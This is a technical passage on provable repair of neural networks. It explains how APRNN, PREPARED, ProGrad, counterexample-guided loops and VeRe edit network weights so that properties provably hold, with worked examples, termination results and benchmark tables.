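3. It runs every corner through the same layers with the weights of layer k and the biases from k onwards as unknowns. At each activation function it applies the conditional version and collects the condition. All corners of a polytope use the same reference point.
4. It adds the output constraints at every corner.
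5. It asks a linear-programming solver for the smallest change that meets all the conditions. If there is none, it reports failure.

"Smallest" here refers to both the changes in the parameters and the changes in the output at the corners, compared with the original network. The solver minimises the L∞ norm and a normalised L1 norm of both. Tao and colleagues use these quantities as a proxy for low drawdown, but the outputs they compare all belong to corners of the repaired polytopes. For inputs elsewhere, the only safeguard is that the parameters change little.

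VPolytopeRepair first makes the network locally linear and then imposes the property. The user supplies a list of slices, where slice (i, j) covers layers i through j − 1, counting from 0. For each slice in turn, VPolytopeRepair calls Shift&Assert with no output constraints, so the call only has to put every corner of a polytope on the same side of each neuron's border. A slice can start no later than the previous slice's j, because all earlier layers must already be locally linear. After the last slice, one more call to Shift&Assert imposes the output constraints.

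The worked example uses the single slice (0, 1) to turn N1 into N4, then a final call with k = 1 to produce N5. For the collision-avoidance network N2,9, Tao and colleagues shifted the six hidden layers one at a time, with slices (0, 1), (1, 2) and so on up to (5, 6), and imposed the properties through the output layer. In another experiment, they took the first three hidden layers as one slice. This needs fewer linear programs, but only the first layer's weights and the biases of all three layers can vary.

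APRNN doesn't need to shift any layers to repair a list of points, because every network is locally linear on a single point. It can therefore repair points in a very large network by changing only a late layer, and the linear program doesn't grow with the layers before it. Repairing a region usually requires changing earlier layers too. If a neuron in the first layer switches on or off inside the polytope, APRNN has to shift that layer, even if the final correction involves only the last one.

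### Why the repaired network satisfies the property

The proof follows a polytope through the network layer by layer. Let v₁ to vₘ be its corners. Any point x in the polytope is a weighted average of them,

x = λ₁v₁ + … + λₘvₘ,  with no λ negative and all of them adding up to 1.

A neuron in the first layer receives a linear function of x, so its input at x is the same weighted average of its inputs at the corners. The conditions keep its inputs at all the corners on the same side of zero, so its input at x is on that side too. The neuron therefore either passes its input on throughout the polytope or outputs 0 throughout, and its output is linear in x in both cases. The second layer then also receives linear functions of x, and the same argument applies to it and to each later layer, so N′ is linear on the polytope.

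For every output constraint (c, d) it follows that

c·N′(x) + d = λ₁(c·N′(v₁) + d) + … + λₘ(c·N′(vₘ) + d) ≥ 0,

because the linear program has made every bracket non-negative. Hence N′ satisfies the property at x, and x was arbitrary.

Neither call can undo the effect of the other. The final call starts from layers that are already locally linear and does not change those before layer k. From layer k onwards, it imposes the on-off conditions again along with the property.

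The last part of the argument is older than APRNN. Sotoudeh and Thakur apply it to each linear piece of a polytope separately, and *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* uses it to show that, for linear models, the worst counterexamples always lie at corners. APRNN adds a step that changes an ordinary network so that the argument applies to the whole polytope.

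The proof holds for any solution that meets the conditions, not just the smallest one. In the documentation for the *APRNN* code (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023), the developers warn that their solver is not deterministic and that a second run may produce a different repaired network. Both networks would have the same guarantee, though their accuracy on other inputs may differ slightly.

### Running time

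Each corner adds one condition for every neuron in the slice and, in the final call, also one for every output constraint. When APRNN shifts a hidden layer of N2,9 for a single five-dimensional box, the box has 32 corners and the layer has 50 neurons, giving 1,600 conditions. A layer between two hidden layers has 2,500 weights and 50 biases as unknowns, so the linear program is small.

VPolytopeRepair solves one linear program per slice plus a final one. The size of each program is polynomial in the number of corners and the size of the network, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the whole method runs in polynomial time. This bound doesn't depend on the number of linear regions in the polytope, because APRNN doesn't compute the borders between them and only requires that no borders remain inside the polytope after repair.

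The bound is polynomial in the number of corners the user lists, not in the dimension. A d-dimensional box has 2ᵈ corners.

### Repairs that the method misses

Tao and colleagues show that APRNN is incomplete with three points to the right of N1's last kink:

y(2.5) ≤ 0.4,  y(3) ≥ 0.5,  y(3.5) ≤ 0.5.

N1 outputs 0.5 at all three points, so only the first requirement fails. By default, each point serves as its own reference. All three turn on b and c and leave a off, so the repaired network would have to compute the same linear function at all of them. But 3 is halfway between 2.5 and 3.5, so its output would be the average of their outputs, which is at most 0.45. The linear program therefore has no solution, whichever layer it is allowed to change. PRDNN fails for the same reason.

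An ordinary network can meet the requirements with a kink between 2.5 and 3. Lowering b's bias from −2 to −2.7 and the output bias from −0.5 to −0.85 gives outputs of exactly 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 at 2.5, 3 and 3.5. APRNN can find such a repair if the user replaces the reference point for 2.5 with 1.5, where b is off, and keeps the other two. The linear program must then turn b off at 2.5 and leave it on at 3 and 3.5, which puts a kink between 2.5 and 3.

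Using other reference points also avoids the failure at the end of the previous section, where a neuron with input 1 and weight −1 had to output 1. With −1 as the reference point, the neuron counts as on, and APRNN can raise its weight to 1.

This freedom doesn't make the method complete in practice. Three neurons and three points allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of on and off, and the number grows exponentially with the size of the network. Solving the linear program for one combination is quick, but finding the right combination is the hard part of the original problem. APRNN leaves this search to the user, who can try other reference points, slices or layers after a failure. A failed run therefore shows only that no repair exists for the choices made for that run.

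Tao and colleagues note that APRNN is complete for a single point, since the output bias alone can move the output to any required value. The same reasoning extends to a single polytope. Setting the weights of the layer under repair to zero makes every later value constant, and the biases can then give each neuron the required sign and the output any value. The linear programs therefore have solutions if some output satisfies the constraints. A constant output is a poor repair, but the solver will prefer a smaller change if there is one. Failures come from conflicts between several points or polytopes.

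### What the linearity requirement excludes

Local linearity is sufficient for the proof, but many correct networks don't have it. The worked example contains one. Take N5's output layer and attach it to N1's original hidden layer, without any shift:

y = 0.2·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 2) + 0.6·ReLU(0.5x) − 0.2.

The left interval gives the same outputs as before. On the right interval, the output rises from 0.25 at 1.5 to 0.4 at 2 and falls to 0.2 at 3, so it stays within the permitted range. This network satisfies the whole property with fewer changed parameters than N5. APRNN rejects it because it has a kink at x = 2.

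The user can recover this repair by splitting the interval at 2 and listing the two halves as separate polytopes. The hidden layer of N1 is already linear on each half, so no shift is needed, and the off condition z ≤ 0 allows b to be exactly on its border at x = 2. But this requires knowing where the border is, which APRNN was designed to avoid. Splitting at arbitrary places also gives the function more freedom to bend, but it adds more corners.

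If two polytopes overlap in more than a boundary, the repaired network must compute the same linear function on both, because two linear functions that agree on a region with an interior are identical. If they only touch, a kink may run along the shared face but nowhere else in either polytope. In one experiment, Tao and colleagues cover the entire input regions of N2,9's properties with small simplices (the five-dimensional counterpart of triangles), so every kink left in the covered area has to follow the faces of these simplices. If two separate polytopes end up with the same activation pattern, the network is also linear on the space between them, which the property may not cover.

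APRNN also requires activation functions with linear pieces. Sigmoid and tanh have none, so it cannot handle them. Hardswish has two, but its middle section is curved, and the method has to push every repaired input out of it. If a neuron receives −2, for example, the repair must lower that value to −3 or below, even if the network already gives the right answer. This requirement applies to both single points and regions. It may partly explain why repairing 100 foggy digits lowered a Hardswish network's accuracy on clean digits by 25 percentage points, compared with about one point for a ReLU network of the same size.

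Tao and colleagues also report pointwise repairs of a network with GELU, the activation function of many language models. GELU approaches two straight lines but is not exactly linear anywhere, and the paper defines conditional versions only for ReLU and Hardswish. One can confirm a repair on a finite list of inputs by running the repaired network on each of them, but the proof for polytopes does not extend to GELU. In later work from the same group, *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur present a method that repairs image-recognition Transformers without changing their architecture and guarantees correct classification for a finite set of images.

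Finally, the corners must be few enough to list. A robustness property that lets each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit vary independently describes a box with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, although only 1,568 inequalities define it. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) attributes APRNN's failure to scale to general polytopes to this enumeration, and replaces the corners with bounds on the network's output.

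## Bounding the output as a function of the new weights

A repair method can avoid listing a region's corners by expressing lower and upper bounds on the output over the whole region in terms of the unknown weights, then requiring these bounds to satisfy the property. PREPARED (Tao and Thakur, NeurIPS 2024) does this with one linear program and keeps the network's original architecture.

### One neuron on a box

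A single neuron without an activation function illustrates the idea. It computes

z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

each input xᵢ varies independently between lᵢ and uᵢ, and z must be at least c everywhere in this box. Each input appears in only one term, so z is smallest when every term is as small as it can be. The term wᵢxᵢ is smallest at lᵢ if wᵢ is positive and at uᵢ if wᵢ is negative. Hence

smallest z = b + min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(wₙlₙ, wₙuₙ).

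In repair the weights are unknown, so their signs are unknown too, and a linear program can't contain a minimum. It can contain one extra variable vᵢ per input, with the constraints

vᵢ ≤ wᵢlᵢ,  vᵢ ≤ wᵢuᵢ,  b + v₁ + … + vₙ ≥ c.

The first two constraints keep vᵢ at or below the smaller product, so b plus the sum of the vᵢ never exceeds the minimum of z. If that total is at least c, z is too. This encoding excludes no valid weights, because the solver can set each vᵢ equal to the smaller product.

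With 16 inputs, the box has 65,536 corners, and APRNN would need a constraint at each. The encoding above needs 32 inequalities and one sum constraint. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, it needs 1,568 inequalities and one sum constraint.

An upper bound works the same way with the inequalities reversed. Tao and Thakur prove that this encoding gives exact bounds for every neuron in a layer, as long as the limits on the layer's inputs are known numbers.

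### ReLUs and later layers

Beyond the first edited layer, the bounds depend on the new weights, so they become variables of the linear program instead of known numbers. Let L and U be the lower and upper bounds on a ReLU's input. The exact upper bound on its output is max(U, 0), which the program expresses with a variable H and the constraints H ≥ U and H ≥ 0. The sloping line that verifiers normally use would not work here because it requires fixed L and U, and fixed values that were valid for every possible choice of weights would be too far apart for the line to be useful.

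The lower bound is harder because the exact one is max(L, 0). The program would need to require a variable to lie below L *or* below 0, and a linear program cannot express "or". PREPARED instead uses kL, fixing a constant k between 0 and 1 in advance for each neuron. Setting k = 1 gives the exact bound for a neuron that is always on, but if L is −3, it gives −3 when the true minimum is 0. Setting k = 0 gives a bound of 0, which is exact for any neuron that can be off but too low for one that is always on.

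The next layer multiplies these bounds by its own weights. Like APRNN, PREPARED keeps the weights of later layers fixed and lets only their biases change, so the sign of each weight is known. To bound a neuron from above, PREPARED uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight.

It treats the property in the same way. The constraint "the score for 7 is at least the score for 5" becomes the requirement that the lower bound on 7's score is at least the upper bound on 5's score.

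Tao and Thakur also derive bounds for the smooth activation functions tanh, sigmoid and ELU, so in principle their proof extends to regions where APRNN cannot work. For tanh, the upper bound is the higher of a horizontal line and a sloping line that touches the right-hand half of the curve.

The user can choose to edit only the last few layers. A verification tool such as auto-LiRPA then computes numerical bounds on the inputs to the first edited layer, and the size of the linear program depends only on that layer and those after it.

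The proof proceeds layer by layer. For any weights that satisfy the inequalities, if a layer's inputs lie within their bounds, its outputs lie within theirs. The network's output therefore stays within the final bounds for every input in the region, and the program's constraints ensure that those bounds satisfy the property. The number of inequalities is polynomial in the size of the edited layers, so a solver can find the smallest change in polynomial time.

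When a property can be satisfied in more than one way, as with property 8 of the collision-avoidance system, PREPARED needs a mixed-integer solver, which can handle "or" but isn't guaranteed to run in polynomial time. PREPARED's formula also requires the same alternative to hold throughout the region, though the property allows different alternatives to hold at different inputs.

### What loose bounds cost

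PREPARED allows the network to be nonlinear on the region, so kinks can stay where they are. However, its own bounds must prove the property, and they may be much looser than the true output range.

For example, the small network N1 from the earlier sections computes y = 0.5a − 0.5b + c − 0.5, and the property requires an output between 0 and 0.4 for x from 1.5 to 3. The true outputs on this interval range from 0.25 to 0.5, so lowering the output bias by 0.1 repairs the network completely.

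Suppose PREPARED may change only the output layer. On the interval, a is 0, b ranges from 0 to 1 and c from 0.75 to 1.5. With the original weights, the upper bound on y is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the lower bound is 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.25. No input reaches the upper bound, because that would require both c = 1.5, which occurs only at x = 3, and b = 0, which occurs only when x ≤ 2.

Lowering the bias moves both bounds down but leaves them 1.25 apart, while the property allows a gap of 0.4, so the linear program has to shrink the weights. The smallest solution in the L1 norm sets b's output weight to 0, cuts c's from 1 to about 0.53 and raises the bias to −0.4. The total change is 1.07, although 0.1 would have been enough.

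The program has no solution if we also require the output to be at most −0.5 at x = 0, which N1 already satisfies. All three hidden neurons are 0 there, so the output bias must be at most −0.5. The lower bound on the interval can then reach 0 only if c's output weight is at least 2/3, and that weight alone puts the bounds 0.5 apart. Changing only the bias, to −0.6, would nevertheless satisfy both requirements.

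Splitting the region tightens the bounds. If the user cuts the interval into six equal pieces and lists each as a separate region, the original weights with a bias of −0.725 pass every test. PREPARED leaves the splitting to the user and solves its program once, whereas ProRepair alternates between repair and verification until a verifier certifies the result.

For a ReLU network and a single region, loose bounds alone can't make the program infeasible if the parameters may change freely. As with APRNN, a network with a constant output is always available. Setting the parameters of the hidden layers under repair to 0 makes all the bounds inside the network 0, and the output bias can then take any value the property permits. A high success rate on single properties is therefore weak evidence for the method unless the change in accuracy is also measured.

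### Results on competition benchmarks

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on 12 of the 15 benchmarks from the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. They left out two because their program did not support the sigmoid function, and a third because computing the bounds ran out of memory.

The experiments compare PREPARED with two loops built from earlier editing methods. One loop fine-tunes with DL2, which adds a penalty to the training loss when the network violates the property. The other uses APRNN to repair the counterexamples that DL2's search finds. Both stop when α,β-CROWN, a competition-winning verifier, confirms the property.

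| Task | Time limit | Cases | PREPARED | DL2 with verifier | APRNN with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One violated property | 10 minutes | 423 | 423 | 185 | 117 |
| All of a network's properties together | 1 hour | 66 | 62 | 45 | 48 |

PREPARED needed at most 45 seconds for a single property and usually under 10. On the ACAS Xu networks, it solved all 47 single-property cases and repaired all 42 networks for all their properties together. The DL2 loop solved none of the single-property cases in ten minutes, but it repaired 38 of the 42 networks for all their properties when it had an hour, so the time limit may account for part of the gap between the two methods.

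The four failures were one reinforcement-learning network and all three networks from a benchmark for predicting the remaining useful life of equipment. PREPARED had solved all 27 single-property cases in that benchmark, so it failed there only when the properties had to hold at the same time. Tao and Thakur don't give a cause. The bounds may have been too loose, or no repair may have existed within the layers and the limit of ±10 per parameter that they allowed.

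The benchmarks in these tests don't include the data needed to measure accuracy. The 423 successes therefore show that the method is fast and produces proofs, but not that the edited networks still perform their original task.

### Results on images and text

The image experiments do measure accuracy. Tao and Thakur edited two classifiers, one with 17.2 million parameters for the small photographs of CIFAR10 and one with 51.9 million for TinyImageNet. For each, they chose 50 foggy images that the network misclassified. The edited network had to correctly classify each of these images and every variant in which no pixel value changes by more than 0.5/255 (CIFAR10) or 1/255 (TinyImageNet). SABR and STAPS in the table are methods that train networks for this kind of robustness, also in a loop with a verifier.

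| Method | CIFAR10: images proved robust | Accuracy | Time | TinyImageNet: images proved robust | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0 of 50 | 79.24% | – | 0 of 50 | 28.85% | – |
| PREPARED | 50 | 75.25% | 88 s | 50 | 28.16% | 663 s |
| DL2 with verifier | 50 | 73.59% | 4,780 s | 47 | 22.83% | 4 h (limit) |
| SABR with verifier | 50 | 57.10% | 38 s | 50 | 20.24% | 230 s |
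| STAPS with verifier | 50 | 57.38% | 15 s | 50 | 20.84% | 112 s |
| APRNN | 5 | 78.96% | 20 s | 12 | 28.75% | 417 s |

Among the methods that repaired all 50 images, PREPARED kept the most accuracy. But its repairs lowered the share of ordinary test images on which a verifier could prove robustness, from 75.77% to 71.45% on CIFAR10 and from 20.46% to 16.80% on TinyImageNet. On 200 variants of the repaired TinyImageNet images with heavier or lighter fog, PREPARED got 149 right, while the three fine-tuning loops each got at least 190.

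Tao and Thakur allowed edits as far back as the fifth-last layer, but the results they report come from editing only the last layer. The verifier's bounds on everything before that layer therefore stayed fixed, and the program had no ReLUs to relax.

They did the same with BERT, a Transformer, on classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative. Their verifier could handle only some sentences. At a disturbance of 0.0001 it could handle 66, of which it had already certified 60. PREPARED increased the number certified to all 66 in 16 minutes, and accuracy fell from 84.07% to 83.52%. At a disturbance of 0.0005, PREPARED increased the number certified from 24 of 26 to all 26, with an accuracy of 82.42%. DL2 with a verifier reduced the number of certified sentences in both cases.

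In a final experiment, PREPARED edited the last three layers of a network trained to simulate hot rock rising through the Earth's mantle, so that the network conserves mass on the whole convex hull of its training data. The edit reduced the error in mass conservation from about 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻¹², the same as in the simulation data, but raised the network's prediction error from 0.26% to 0.50%.

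All these figures are the developers' own, and they did not release their code, citing intellectual-property restrictions.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes ProF, a method for repairing discrimination in neural networks. Earlier fairness repairs often had no provable guarantee, so ProF uses interval bounds to enclose a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs.

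### Constraints on the gradient

The properties so far have restricted the network's output. ProGrad (Tao and Thakur, 2025) restricts the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when an input changes. Physical laws and safety limits for control systems are often expressed as constraints on gradients. Many explanations of a network's decisions also use gradients to estimate how much each pixel or word contributed.

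ProGrad works on a finite list of inputs and fixes an activation pattern for each one, as APRNN does, instead of using PREPARED's bounds. Once the pattern is fixed, the gradient of a ReLU network is a product of weight matrices, with the rows for inactive neurons set to zero. If only the first edited layer's weights are unknown, the product is linear in them because they appear in it once. Biases don't appear in the gradient, but they can help satisfy the constraints that keep each neuron active or inactive.

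In N1 at x = 1, only neuron c is on. Its output weight is 1 and its weight on x, w_c, is 0.5, so the slope of the output is 0.5. To reduce the slope to at most 0.2, the linear program requires that w_c ≤ 0.2, that c stays on at x = 1, and that a and b stay off. The smallest repair sets w_c to 0.2, which also lowers the output at x = 1 from 0 to −0.3. If that matters, the user can constrain the output in the same program, and a bias will change to offset the drop.

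In most of their experiments, Tao and Thakur made networks reproduce a given explanation. For the image classifiers ResNet152 and ResNet50, they required the Grad-CAM heat map for a noisy photograph that the network misclassified to match the one for the clean photograph. For two small language models, they used sentences whose sentiment the model misclassified, and required the contribution of each word or word fragment, as estimated by Integrated Gradients, to match that in a larger model that classified the sentence correctly. ProGrad met every constraint in all eight tests. The table gives the share of constraints that each network met before the edit and after the most successful fine-tuning.

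| Network | Inputs | Constraints met originally | After best fine-tuning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after ProGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 100 | 7.06% | 6.61% | 78.31% | 78.08% |
| ResNet152 | 1,000 | 30.85% | 34.34% | 78.31% | 77.43% |
| ResNet50 | 100 | 7.35% | 6.80% | 76.13% | 75.38% |
| ResNet50 | 1,000 | 31.21% | 31.67% | 76.13% | 74.33% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 100 | 25.45% | 52.67% | 60.55% | 60.67% |
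| Llama 3.2, 1B | 200 | 38.15% | 67.07% | 60.55% | 59.63% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 100 | 26.55% | 32.18% | 85.89% | 88.19% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 200 | 35.73% | 37.75% | 85.89% | 88.07% |

The networks met more of the constraints to begin with in the tests with more inputs, because those tests allowed larger deviations from the target. The edits took between 9 minutes and just under 4 hours. They carried over only partly to similar inputs. After the edit made for 1,000 images, ResNet152 met 42.35% of the constraints on 4,000 related photographs, up from 32.98%, with a looser tolerance.

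Every edit in the table changed only the last layer. No ReLU follows that layer, so the gradient is linear in the layer's weights without any on-off conditions. The part of ProGrad that handles activation patterns therefore did not affect these results.

It is also unclear how useful a matching explanation is. A heat map can help reveal that a network relies on the wrong part of an image, but it is less informative once someone has edited the network to produce that heat map. Tao and Thakur warn that someone could misuse their method to tamper with a network's interpretation.

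The remaining experiment uses a constraint closer to a safety limit. A network with tanh activations learned the function sin(x) − x·cos(x) for x from 0 to 3π. Its slope is x·sin(x), which lies between −x and x. After ordinary training, the network's slope fell outside this range at 4.3% of the 2,048 training points. ProGrad removed all the violations in ten seconds and reduced the error in the output and the slope.

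The guarantee covers those 2,048 points but not the inputs between them. In a ReLU network the gradient is constant on each linear region, so a constraint at one point holds throughout the region around it, though that region may be small. A tanh network has no linear regions, and its slope can exceed the limit between two neighbouring points. Tao and Thakur leave gradient constraints on whole regions to future work and suggest adapting ideas from APRNN and PREPARED.

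## Using a verifier to find faulty neurons and counterexamples

PRDNN, APRNN and PREPARED all limit which weights may change, because their linear programs can't contain products of unknowns. Gradient descent can adjust every weight in every layer at once, and it works with any common activation function. But it uses only the training examples, and it can't prove that the network makes no errors on inputs between them. If the network violates the property, a verifier can return a counterexample for the optimiser to train on. If the verifier proves the property, the repair is finished.

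### The counterexample loop

Counterexample-guided repair repeats four steps:

1. Run the verifier on the current network. If it proves the property, return the network.
2. Otherwise, add the counterexample it found to a list.
3. Change the weights until the network meets the output constraints on every input in the list.
4. Go back to step 1.

Old counterexamples stay on the list because a change that fixes the newest one can break an earlier one.

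Goldberger and colleagues used an exact solver for step 3 of this loop. Other versions add the counterexamples to the training data or continue training with the constraints built in.

Take the small network N1 again, with the requirement that its output lie between 0 and 0.4 for x from 1.5 to 3. N1 outputs 0.5 from x = 2 to x = 3. Suppose only the output layer may change, step 3 finds the smallest change in the L1 norm, and the verifier first returns x = 3. The smallest change that fixes this point lowers neuron c's output weight from 1 to about 0.933, which brings the output at x = 3 down to 0.4. The verifier then finds x = 2, where the output is still about 0.433. With both points on the list, lowering c's weight to 0.9 is enough. The verifier can now prove that the repaired network meets the requirement, because its output stays between 0.175 and 0.4 on the whole interval.

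The total change is 0.1. PREPARED needed 1.07 for the same property and layer, because it had to prove the property with its own loose bounds while the weights were still unknown. In the loop, the verifier checks one fixed network at a time, so it can split the interval and use tight bounds. The kink at x = 2 also stays where it was, which would not have been possible with APRNN.

Every successful run ends with a proof about the network that the loop returns. The proof depends only on the final weights, so it holds whether an exact solver or gradient descent produced them. The loop is therefore sound whenever its verifier is, although a poor repair step can still ruin the network's accuracy or keep the loop from ending.

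An incomplete verifier is good enough for the final proof, but it can stall the loop before that. If its bounds are too loose to prove a property that already holds, there is no counterexample to add to the list, and someone has to split the region or use a more precise verifier.

### When the loop is known to end

Boetius, Leue and Sutter study the loop in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*. Robust optimisation deals with problems that have infinitely many constraints, such as one for every input in a region. One way to solve such a problem is to keep only finitely many constraints, solve that easier problem, add the constraint that its solution violates most, and repeat. Counterexample-guided repair does exactly this if the verifier always returns the worst counterexample, meaning the input on which the network violates the output constraints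 by the largest amount.

It follows from this view that the loop returns an optimal repair if it ends. Goldberger and colleagues relied on this for the smallest weight change, and Boetius and colleagues prove it for any objective and for local minima. The result assumes that step 3 finds a minimum. If step 3 uses gradient descent, the repair is still certified but may not be optimal.

Whether the loop ends depends on the model, the inputs the property covers, and the kind of counterexample the verifier supplies.

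| Model | Inputs covered | Counterexamples | Does the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear support vector machine, deep linear network | Polytope | Worst | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Box | Worst, taken at a corner | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded set | Worst | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded set | Worst | Not always |
| Any model, even linear regression | Bounded set | Any | Not always |

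Both positive results assume linear output constraints and rely on a polytope having finitely many corners. For a linear model, the worst counterexample always lies at one of these corners, so the verifier must eventually return a corner that is already on the list. The current weights satisfy the constraints at every point on the list, so if the worst input is one of those points, the property holds everywhere.

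A single ReLU or sigmoid neuron isn't linear, but its output is monotone in each input. One can therefore move any worst counterexample in a box along each axis in turn to a side of the box without reducing the violation. This leads to a corner that is just as bad, so the same counting argument applies.

In a network with hidden layers, the worst input can lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change, so there is no finite list of candidates. This is the case that matters for repair, because collision-avoidance properties cover bounded boxes of inputs and robustness properties cover small, bounded disturbances. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that repair terminates in this case.

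They do have a counterexample for unbounded inputs. In its simplest form, the network has one adjustable parameter θ and the property requires

max(θ − x, 0) + max(−θ, 0) ≥ 1  for every real x,

while the repair minimises max(−θ, 0). The solution is θ = −1. But suppose the loop starts at θ = 0, where the objective is already as small as it can be. The verifier may return x = 0, and raising θ to 1 fixes that point at no cost. Next it may return x = 1, θ goes up to 2, and so on forever. The loop moves further from the solution in every round.

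The last row of the table covers verifiers that stop at the first counterexample they find, which Boetius and colleagues call early-exit verifiers. Suppose θ − x must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1, and the repair minimises the size of θ. The answer is θ = 1, and the repair would find it in one round if the verifier returned the worst input, x = 1. An early-exit verifier could instead return x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest point, so θ never passes 1/2 and never reaches 1.

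The trouble in this last example arises because each repair only just meets its constraint. If every repair had to exceed the limit by 0.01, θ would grow by more than 0.01 per round and reach 1 after at most 100 rounds. The same argument works for neural networks if the inputs and weights are bounded. Suppose each repair must meet every constraint on the list by a margin δ. The current network violates a constraint at the new counterexample, but every later network satisfies that constraint there by at least δ. Since the output changes only gradually with the weights, every later set of weights must be at least some fixed distance from the current one. Only finitely many sets of weights that far apart fit within the bounds, so the loop must end whichever counterexamples the verifier returns.

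The loop may still end in failure if no weights within the limits satisfy the whole list with the margin. This argument gives an upper bound on the number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the bound is no use for predicting the running time. The case where the loop requires no margin and looks for the exact minimum remains open.

### Is the worst counterexample worth finding?

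Verifiers that return the worst counterexample have stronger theoretical support, but most available verifiers exit early. Boetius and colleagues therefore modified one verifier, ERAN, to do either. They repaired 50 cases on an MNIST network, 34 on ACAS Xu networks, 100 on a small network that predicts collisions between particles, and 50 on the small networks at the first stage of a learned database index. For step 3 they used SpecRepair, an earlier method that trains the network under constraints.

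On MNIST and ACAS Xu, the worst counterexamples usually led to a repair in fewer rounds, but finding them took so long that the early-exit version was faster in most cases. On the two smaller benchmarks, the running times rarely differed by more than 30 seconds. Some repairs failed, but the endless sequence that the theory allows wasn't a problem in practice, perhaps partly because gradient steps rarely stop exactly at the limit.

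A falsifier searches for counterexamples but can't prove that there are none. The one in these experiments uses gradient descent on the input instead of the weights, and it was about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier. Boetius and colleagues ran it first and called the verifier only when the falsifier found nothing more. Ideally the verifier would then run only once, to give the final proof, but it often found further counterexamples and several more rounds followed. The combination was still much faster on MNIST. The falsifier also sometimes found worse violations than the early-exit verifier did, which could reduce the number of rounds. Using it doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the verifier must still give the final proof.

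One experiment shows how often a heuristic loop misses a repair that exists. It used 100 linear regression models from the second stage of the database index. Each model has a single input, so every property covers an interval. The constraints at the interval's two endpoints give a quadratic program, which a solver can solve exactly without a loop.

| Method | Models that satisfy the property, error bound 100 | Models that satisfy the property, error bound 150 |
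|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program | 72% | 97% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Ouroboros | 30% | 77% |

The quadratic program finds a repair whenever one exists. At the tighter bound it found none for 28 of the 100 models, so no repair existed for those. Of the other 72, SpecRepair failed on 14, and Ouroboros, another counterexample-guided method, failed on 42. These figures include models that needed no repair. The models are about the simplest one could repair, and exact answers are rarely available for neural networks. When a repair loop fails on a network, it is hard to tell whether the property was impossible to satisfy or the search missed a repair.

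### Training a certified network from data

*Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, University of Padova, 2024) uses the loop to build a network from a dataset. The method trains a network, uses a verifier to find a counterexample, adds corrected examples to the training data and trains again.

A counterexample says which input goes wrong but not what the output should be. Their method chooses the permitted output closest to the one the network gave. Their example is

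N(x) = −max(0, 2x + 8) + 5·max(0, −3x − 7) + 2,

which must not be positive when x is zero or less. The verifier finds x = −3, where the output is 10. The closest permitted output is 0, so the pair (−3, 0) joins the training set. The method then samples more points around this pair and keeps those that satisfy the property, which is cheaper than asking the verifier for each one. Choosing the closest output is meant to disturb the original data as little as possible. It also puts the target exactly on the limit, however, and training that minimises an average squared error can end up slightly on the wrong side of it.

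The properties can be more varied than those in most repair work. They can combine linear inequalities in any way using "and", "or" and "not", and the condition on the output may refer to the input. A requirement like ACAS Xu's property 8, which accepts either of two advisories, can be expressed without strengthening it first.

Zavatteri and colleagues concede that their loop may run for a very long time or forever. They argue that it ends with high probability, because a large enough ReLU network can satisfy any such property that is satisfiable and, according to learning theory, a finite number of examples is enough to learn it. This argument has a gap, because results of that kind normally guarantee a small average error, whereas the verifier accepts no violation anywhere. They leave a fuller analysis of termination to later work.

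The test case was a robot that moves through a room with people and animals. A network with 28 inputs scores how appropriate each of eight actions would be, and it learns from 11,050 examples that people had rated. The five networks had between 54 and 100 hidden neurons, small enough for a complete verifier. Zavatteri and colleagues call their program a proof of concept. For an existing network, the approach has the drawbacks of retraining, since it needs the original data and a full training run in every round.

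A verifier can also return more than one unsafe input at a time. *Veritex*, a verification tool, can compute the entire set of unsafe inputs, and its repair option outputs a network that provably satisfies the property.

### How VeRe chooses which neurons to change

Counterexamples identify inputs on which the network fails, but not which part of the network causes the failure. Changing every weight gives the optimiser the most freedom, but it can damage anything else the network has learned. Several repair methods therefore begin with fault localization, which means finding the neurons or weights most responsible for the error. They usually use gradients, activation values or causal models. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024) object in *VeRe* that such methods depend heavily on the quality of the faulty examples and on rules of thumb for choosing layers and neurons. VeRe instead uses linear relaxation,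 the technique that many incomplete verifiers use to bound a network's output.

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so in a ReLU network it can be misleading about larger ones. Suppose a hidden neuron has value h = 0.5 and feeds a later neuron that computes ReLU(h − 1). The later neuron is off, so the gradient through it is zero and h seems irrelevant. But if a repair raised h to 2, the later neuron would output 1. Linear relaxation covers the whole range of h. If h can vary from 0 to 2, the later neuron's input varies from −1 to 1, and the upper line of the relaxation is h/2, whose slope of 0.5 shows that h could affect the output.

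VeRe carries the bounds from linear relaxation forward to the output to estimate how far a change in each neuron could move the scores that are wrong. Ma, Yang and colleagues call this estimate the neuron's repair significance. The bounds get looser from layer to layer, so a neuron may look more influential than it is. This is tolerable for choosing where to start, because a wrong choice can reduce accuracy or waste time but doesn't produce a false guarantee.

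VeRe then optimises the parameters of the neurons it identified as problematic. It needs clean data (extra examples that the network should continue to get right) as well as the faulty inputs, because the faulty inputs carry little information about what has to stay the same. PRDNN and APRNN don't need clean data because they keep the weight change small instead.

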